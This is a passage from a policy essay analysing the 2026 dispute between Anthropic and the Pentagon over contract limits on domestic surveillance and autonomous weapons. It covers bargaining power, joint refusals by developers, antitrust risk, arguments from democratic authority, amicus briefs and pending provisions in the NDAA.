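A joint refusal would be much harder for the buyer to overcome. In the invented example, the air force could replace its supplier for 10 once it had approved a second one. If both suppliers kept the ban, it would have to use a weaker model and rebuild its software, which might cost 100. It values removing the ban at only 40, so it would stop insisting. The strength of a joint refusal therefore depends on how far the best remaining model lags behind the refusing developers' models. If open-weight models caught up completely,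 all the leading developers would have little leverage even if they agreed to refuse together.

Each developer may still be tempted to drop the limit. Suppose two developers share a military contract worth 30 in total profit. If both keep the limit, the military accepts it and buys from both, so each earns 15. If only one drops it, that developer earns the whole 30, the other earns nothing, and the limit no longer restrains the military. If both drop it, each still earns 15, but without the limit. These figures are also invented, and they leave out any value a company puts on refusing when its refusal has no effect.

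A company that values restraining the military at 50 gets 65 if both companies hold firm (15 in profit plus 50) and 30 if it alone gives way, so it will hold firm as long as it trusts the other to do so. A company that values the restraint at only 10 gets 25 if both hold firm and 30 if it alone gives way. Unless its incentives change, it will give way even if it is certain that the other won't.

In February 2026, employees at Google and OpenAI tried to provide the reassurance. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they accused the Pentagon of making each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter*. They also asked the leaders of both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic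 mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The Decoder counted about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI in the letter's early days. As the deadline approached, there were more than 300 from Google and more than 60 from OpenAI. The total reached nearly 900 by 10 March. More than 100 Google AI employees separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to adopt the same two limits for Gemini. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes similar letters signed by workers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies.

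Executives could learn from the letter what many of their employees thought, but not what the other company's executives would do. The letter also left out xAI, which had recently agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems. One willing supplier with a good enough model can defeat a joint refusal. OpenAI signed a contract with the "all lawful purposes" clause the day after the employees published their appeal.

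OpenAI's contract ended up with a limit on surveillance similar to the one the letter had asked for, but its limit on autonomous weapons was much weaker. The employees may have had some influence, but OpenAI was also under pressure from customers, and Altman had said before the deal that the company shared Anthropic's red lines.

### Competition law

Companies that agree on a common limit could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors in the United States from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide by itself not to sell for a particular use, even if it knows its rivals have made the same decision, but it is much riskier for companies to promise one another that they will all refuse.

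The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. They argued that higher fees would improve their clients' defence. The Supreme Court held that they had organised an illegal boycott, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers had a political aim.

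An agreement among AI developers would concern a product's use rather than its price, so a court might examine its effects in detail before condemning it. But safety might be a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court refused to accept this as a reason for limiting competition. The developers would also face the Justice Department, which enforces the Sherman Act and represented the Pentagon against Anthropic.

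Companies have safer ways to reach a common limit. They can publish their own policies independently, and they can generally lobby Congress together for a law that binds everyone. OpenAI tried another way by asking the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. If the buyer writes the same limit into all its contracts, the sellers don't need to agree with one another. OpenAI also said the Pentagon planned a working group with leading AI developers and cloud providers. Such a group could discuss common standards, but competitors would need legal advice before using it to agree on what they would refuse to sell.

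### What the bargaining model leaves out

In the model, a restriction either stays or goes, but real parties can often compromise on the wording, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. Each side is also modeled as a single person. In practice, Hegseth wanted Claude out while some Pentagon staff were slow to give it up, and employees at Google and OpenAI publicly disagreed with demands their own companies were considering.

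Both sides may also misjudge the figures. The Pentagon may have expected Anthropic to give way, in which case it never compared U with C. Anthropic may have expected a much smaller penalty. Both also had to think about future disputes, because backing down could make the next supplier harder for the government to persuade, or bring the developer another demand the following year.

A restriction can also survive bargaining and still have no effect. If the developer can't see how the military uses its product, the buyer may accept the restriction because it expects nobody to notice a breach. U is then close to zero, since the buyer gains little by removing a rule it can already ignore.

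## Who should set the limits

Bargaining power helps explain which restrictions end up in military contracts, but not which ones should be there or who should write them. A developer may be right to want a limit that it should not itself impose, and a government with every right to decide may still decide badly.

### The argument from democratic authority

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic, reporters asked the department's CTO, Emil Michael, about the company's terms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* reports that he would not let any company "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". He didn't object to safeguards but wanted them "tuned for military applications".

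The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, took the same position in a brief to the Washington appeals court. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, put it this way: "operational control can't rest with a private permission structure". The argument has three premises:

1. Decisions about the use of force belong to officials who answer to voters.
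2. A company that restricts lawful military uses of its product has a veto over some of those decisions.
3. A supplier that the military can't easily replace should not have such a veto.

If all three are true, a developer that the military depends on should not restrict lawful uses. A company could still stay out of military work altogether, because the conclusion applies to companies that sell to the military and attach conditions.

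Critics often combine this argument with others. 80,000 Hours' *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), which defends the company, separates the charge that Anthropic is undemocratic from the charge that it is naive because the state will inevitably crush a company that sets conditions on powerful technology. That prediction may turn out to be correct, but it doesn't show that the state would be justified in crushing the company.

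### Whether officials answer to voters

Hardly anyone thinks software executives should decide when a country uses force. But officials may not always answer for their decisions, because voters who have never heard of a classified programme can't punish officials for it. Officials can also exceed the law, as Hegseth did when he banned contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, writes in his part of Nguyen and Horowitz that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets.

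Michael's supporters can reply that courts, Congress and elections exist to deal with officials who break the law. Voters can't remove a company's executives, who might call every policy they disliked unlawful if they could overrule any official they distrusted. This is a good argument against a company that tries to direct the military, but a weaker one against a company that declines to take part, since people don't normally have to help officials they suspect of wrongdoing.

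Michael also relied on Congress's authority for rules that Congress didn't write. The requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons comes from a Pentagon directive, and Hegseth himself ordered the "any lawful use" clause. Hegseth has more democratic authority than Anthropic's executives, because an elected president chose him and the Senate confirmed him, but a company that rejects his clause is not defying an act of Congress.

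### Whether a restriction is a veto

A seller who declines a sale isn't giving anyone orders. If a printer refuses to print recruitment posters, the army can hire another printer. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group that supported Anthropic in court, accepts that the government is also free not to buy from a company that can't meet its terms.

AFPI replies that a company gives up some of this freedom once its product becomes part of military operations. According to Thayer, a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. He wants the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations".

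How much a restriction resembles a veto depends largely on when the company decides. If an army buys a translation model under a contract that forbids using it in interrogations, it knows from the start that it must hire interpreters or buy a second model for that work. If the contract instead allows interrogations that the company approves one at a time by phone, an employee who knows little about the case can stop an operation on the day, which is a veto in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's reported offer to grant exceptions by phone had this problem.

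### Whether dependence changes the answer

AFPI's case is strongest when the military has no alternative supplier. A town with only one electricity company would not let it cut off a hospital because the company's directors disapproved of the treatments. But governments usually impose a duty to supply by law, with rules on prices and a right of appeal, and apply it to every company in the same position. A company that an official threatens during a contract negotiation has none of these protections.

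The buyer can also depend less on the developer, as the Pentagon did when it moved most of its classified work off Claude in about six months. If Anthropic had removed a restriction instead, the Pentagon would still have depended on Claude, and it would still have been a problem for the Pentagon if Anthropic raised its prices or fell behind its rivals.

A country under attack may not have six months. That is a good reason to make a supplier continue through an emergency on the existing terms, but a weaker reason to let the government rewrite those terms, because the military had already agreed to them.

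### What the amicus briefs argued

An amicus brief is an argument that someone outside a case submits to the court. AFPI describes its own as the only one supporting the government in Washington, while far more groups supported Anthropic. Anthropic lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and employees of OpenAI and Google among those that backed its early request to suspend the exclusion. ACLU and CDT offered another brief on its side in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), and Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) also filed one.

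This imbalance is poor evidence that most of these groups want developers to set military limits, because much of the argument was about the penalty. TechNet and three other trade associations objected that the Pentagon had turned a disagreement over commercial terms into a security finding. Another brief, summarised by the legal directory Chambers, complained that the punishment went far beyond defence contracting and targeted Anthropic's views on policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) supported the company but accepted that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks. Someone could agree with all three and still think Anthropic should have dropped its two limits.

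AFPI dealt more directly with who should decide. But even if it is right that officials should control military operations, that alone does not justify the exclusion, because they could exercise that control by choosing a different supplier.

### When the law lags behind

Michael told reporters that the United States already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that went through the democratic process. Amodei answers that legislators wrote those laws when large-scale surveillance took far more work. For example, recording a conversation in a public place can be legal, but in the past nobody could transcribe millions of conversations and work out who held which political views. A government with AI might do this using only legal recordings.

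It is hard to tell whether a gap in the law is an oversight or a choice. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain, but the Senate never voted on it. Michael could say that Congress considered a limit and didn't enact it, so a company shouldn't impose one. Anthropic could reply that the House approved the limit and that the Senate's inaction wasn't a rejection.

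Congress's inaction is weak evidence of what voters want. But a contract that forbids the Pentagon from profiling Americans with purchased data doesn't contradict any instruction from Congress, because no law requires such profiling.

### Reliability and morality

People who side with the Pentagon often point out that Lockheed Martin doesn't tell the Air Force how to fly the F-35. Aircraft makers do specify safe speeds and loads, but these limits concern what the product can do reliably, and few people consider them undemocratic. A clause forbidding the Air Force to bomb a particular country would be very different, because it would concern what the customer ought to do with the product.

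A developer often knows more than the buyer about where its model fails. For example, it may know from its own tests that a model that searches satellite images for missile launchers mistakes four of every 100 lorries for launchers. But the military may know that its tired analysts make six such mistakes in every 100, or that the lorries on a particular road are full of refugees. The developer's knowledge gives it a duty to disclose the error rate and a good reason to withhold the model until someone has tested it properly, but doesn't qualify it to decide how much risk is acceptable in a war.

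A restriction based on reliability should come with a condition for lifting it, such as a maximum error rate in an independent test. If it doesn't, the buyer can reasonably suspect that the developer objects to the work itself and would keep the restriction however reliable the model became.

Developers can't justify moral restrictions by claiming expertise, because executives are no better than soldiers or voters at judging when killing is justified. The best case for these restrictions is that people may refuse to take part in something they think is wrong. A doctor may refuse to help with a lawful execution, but this doesn't give the doctor a say over whether it goes ahead. Likewise, a developer's moral objection can justify turning down a contract or selling only for uses it accepts, but not supervising the military's decisions.

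An essay in Small Wars Journal objects that Anthropic's morality is "selective", because the company refuses some military uses while speeding up the job losses its chief executive predicts. Even if that is fair, it doesn't make mass surveillance less harmful. The objection is a better argument against trusting Anthropic to decide individual cases than against a written limit that anyone can judge on its merits.

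The case for Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is partly about reliability. Amodei wrote that some uses are "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation applies his phrase to both this limit and the company's limit on surveillance. Reliability is a poor argument against surveillance, because a more accurate model could help a government monitor people more effectively. The surveillance limit therefore has to rest mainly on a moral objection and on the claim that the law is out of date.

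Missile defence shows why the distinction is useful. Michael told Pirate Wires that weapons in Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield partly based in space, might have 90 seconds to find and destroy a missile, too little time for a human to make each decision. AI might have to tell the warhead from a decoy. By his account, Anthropic accepted this point. The Republic reports that the dispute over autonomous weapons followed a debate about Golden Dome, and that Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" for such work.

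The moral objection to letting a machine decide to kill someone hardly applies to shooting down an unmanned missile. Reliability is still a concern, because a system that confused decoys with warheads could let a real warhead through. For missile defense, a demanding reliability test would make more sense than a permanent ban.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer run by pacifists forbids an army to use its model against attacking drones, and 80 percent of citizens think the rule is absurd. Voters could fairly expect their government to find another supplier. They would have a much stronger case for making the developer supply its model if no other model worked and the drones were killing people. Even then, a law requiring it to do so, with compensation and a right of appeal, would be better than an official's order.

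If 80 percent of citizens supported a limit that the military wanted to remove, the military could answer that elected officials make these decisions regardless of opinion polls. But it then couldn't consistently cite a restriction's unpopularity as a reason to override it.

Adding a restriction during a war is much harder to defend. Suppose a navy uses a model to plan supply voyages, and three months into a war the developer forbids this because it has come to oppose the war. Ships could run out of fuel before the navy finds a replacement. Musk's reported order to cut Starlink coverage in Ukraine is a real example of the danger. If the developer instead discovers that the model is sending ships to the wrong ports, it should warn the navy immediately and offer a correction, but let the navy decide whether to keep using the model in the meantime.

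The parties could prevent most of this by fixing the terms for the length of the contract and letting the military keep the version of the model it has. A fair rule would also stop the military from demanding new permissions during the contract, though a developer can usually refuse such demands without putting anyone in immediate danger.

Finally, suppose Congress passes a law that expressly permits the military to buy Americans' location records and build profiles from them. A developer could no longer argue that legislators had overlooked the technology, or that it was only waiting for Congress to act. It could still refuse on moral grounds, like the doctor. It could also still object that the model often confused one person with another, because the law wouldn't make the model more accurate.

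If the Pentagon changed its own directive instead, the developer would have a better case for keeping its limit, because nobody outside the executive branch would have approved the change and the public might not see it.

### Other ways to set limits

| Means | Who decides? | Who can undo it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president | A later Congress, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Slow to pass and to update |
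| Military directive | The Pentagon | The Pentagon or the president | The organisation it restrains can rewrite it |
| Independent testing | Evaluators outside the programme | Whoever controls their budget or can ignore their results | Can't settle whether a use is right |
| International agreement | The governments that join | Any government that withdraws | Hard to verify |
| Contract | The developer and the buyer | Both together, or either at renewal | Covers one company's product |

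A statute would be the most democratically legitimate way to set the limits, and it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. Vinh Nguyen, in his half of the same article, wants Congress to codify the revised rules on autonomous weapons and the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon can write a directive faster and in more technical detail than Congress can write a law, but the executive branch can change its own rules just as fast. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum replaced President Biden's list of prohibited uses without a vote in Congress. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, partly because it requires rigorous testing. EPIC sees a loss of protection, but it is comparing the memorandum with Biden's policy, so both can be right. EPIC also objects that the memorandum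 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of American citizens, although the Constitution protects many noncitizens too.

Independent testing could settle many disputes about reliability without giving the developer a veto. If the maker of the launcher-detection model says it is unsafe and the army disagrees, evaluators could run it on images that neither side has seen. The June memorandum calls for independent evaluation and a dedicated test range, according to Nguyen. Evaluators also need protection from the officials who want the system, and enough money to do the work. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its main operational testing office by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports.

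Unlike a domestic rule, an international agreement could ease the worry that an enemy will use the weapon anyway. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under a UN convention in 2014, but the first ten years of talks produced no binding treaty. A US-led declaration on military AI from 2023 is voluntary. Verifying compliance would be difficult because a drone that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and the owner could change it after they left.

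### What Congress has proposed

The most far-reaching proposal still under consideration is in the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. The draft would write into law the Pentagon's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its review process for autonomous weapons.

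The draft would also make the requirement more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the system worked against an enemy that changed tactics, and a central register would list failures and near misses. The draft would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

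None of this would ban lethal autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The officer could probably still let the drone that searches an area for radars choose which one to attack, but someone would have to be able to stop it, and there would be a record of why it chose that radar.

Much of the text comes from a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. It also includes large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into the draft. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin introduced bills of their own. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, a ban that is not in the committee's draft.

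The draft is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. Its rules on autonomy govern what the Pentagon does but don't settle whether a supplier may insist on stricter terms, so the dispute with Anthropic could happen again even if all of those rules became law.

The bill has made little progress, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked it in protest at the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The motion to take it up received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 needed. The House passed its own version by 216 to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a contentious voting bill, to that version before sending it to the Senate.

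In September, POGO expected the two chambers to start negotiating a final text and said the Senate might rely on the committee's draft because it had never passed its own bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House-passed bill with the committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still calling for strong safeguards in the final act. On 17 November, Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urged Congress to pass the bill.

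No final act appears to have become law by early December. The negotiators could still weaken or remove the Senate committee's provisions on AI. Until Congress passes them, its legislation on autonomous weapons mainly requires notifications and reports to its own committees.

### Contracts as a substitute for legislation

Procurement contracts are a poor place to decide how a government may watch its citizens or use autonomous weapons. Company lawyers and Pentagon officials negotiate them in private, so voters have little chance to object, and the people a surveillance system might track have no part in the talks. If the Pentagon breaks a limit, those people usually can't enforce the contract, and the developer may choose not to because it wants to keep its customer. The rules can also differ between suppliers.

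The reply is that Congress has yet to pass the law, and the Pentagon must decide in the meantime what its existing contracts allow. "Any lawful use" is itself a policy choice made through procurement. OpenAI's contract has gaps, but it restricts deliberate tracking of Americans with purchased data, which Congress has not clearly prohibited. If a developer gave up such a clause because Congress ought to write the rule, people would have less protection until Congress did.

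Contracts could also reduce the pressure for a law if legislators believe companies have already dealt with the problem. The developer and the Pentagon can limit this risk by publishing the restriction and making it temporary. A surveillance clause, for instance, could last until Congress passes a law on military purchases of personal data, after which the parties would have to negotiate again. The developer could still refuse the new terms, and the Pentagon could buy from someone else.
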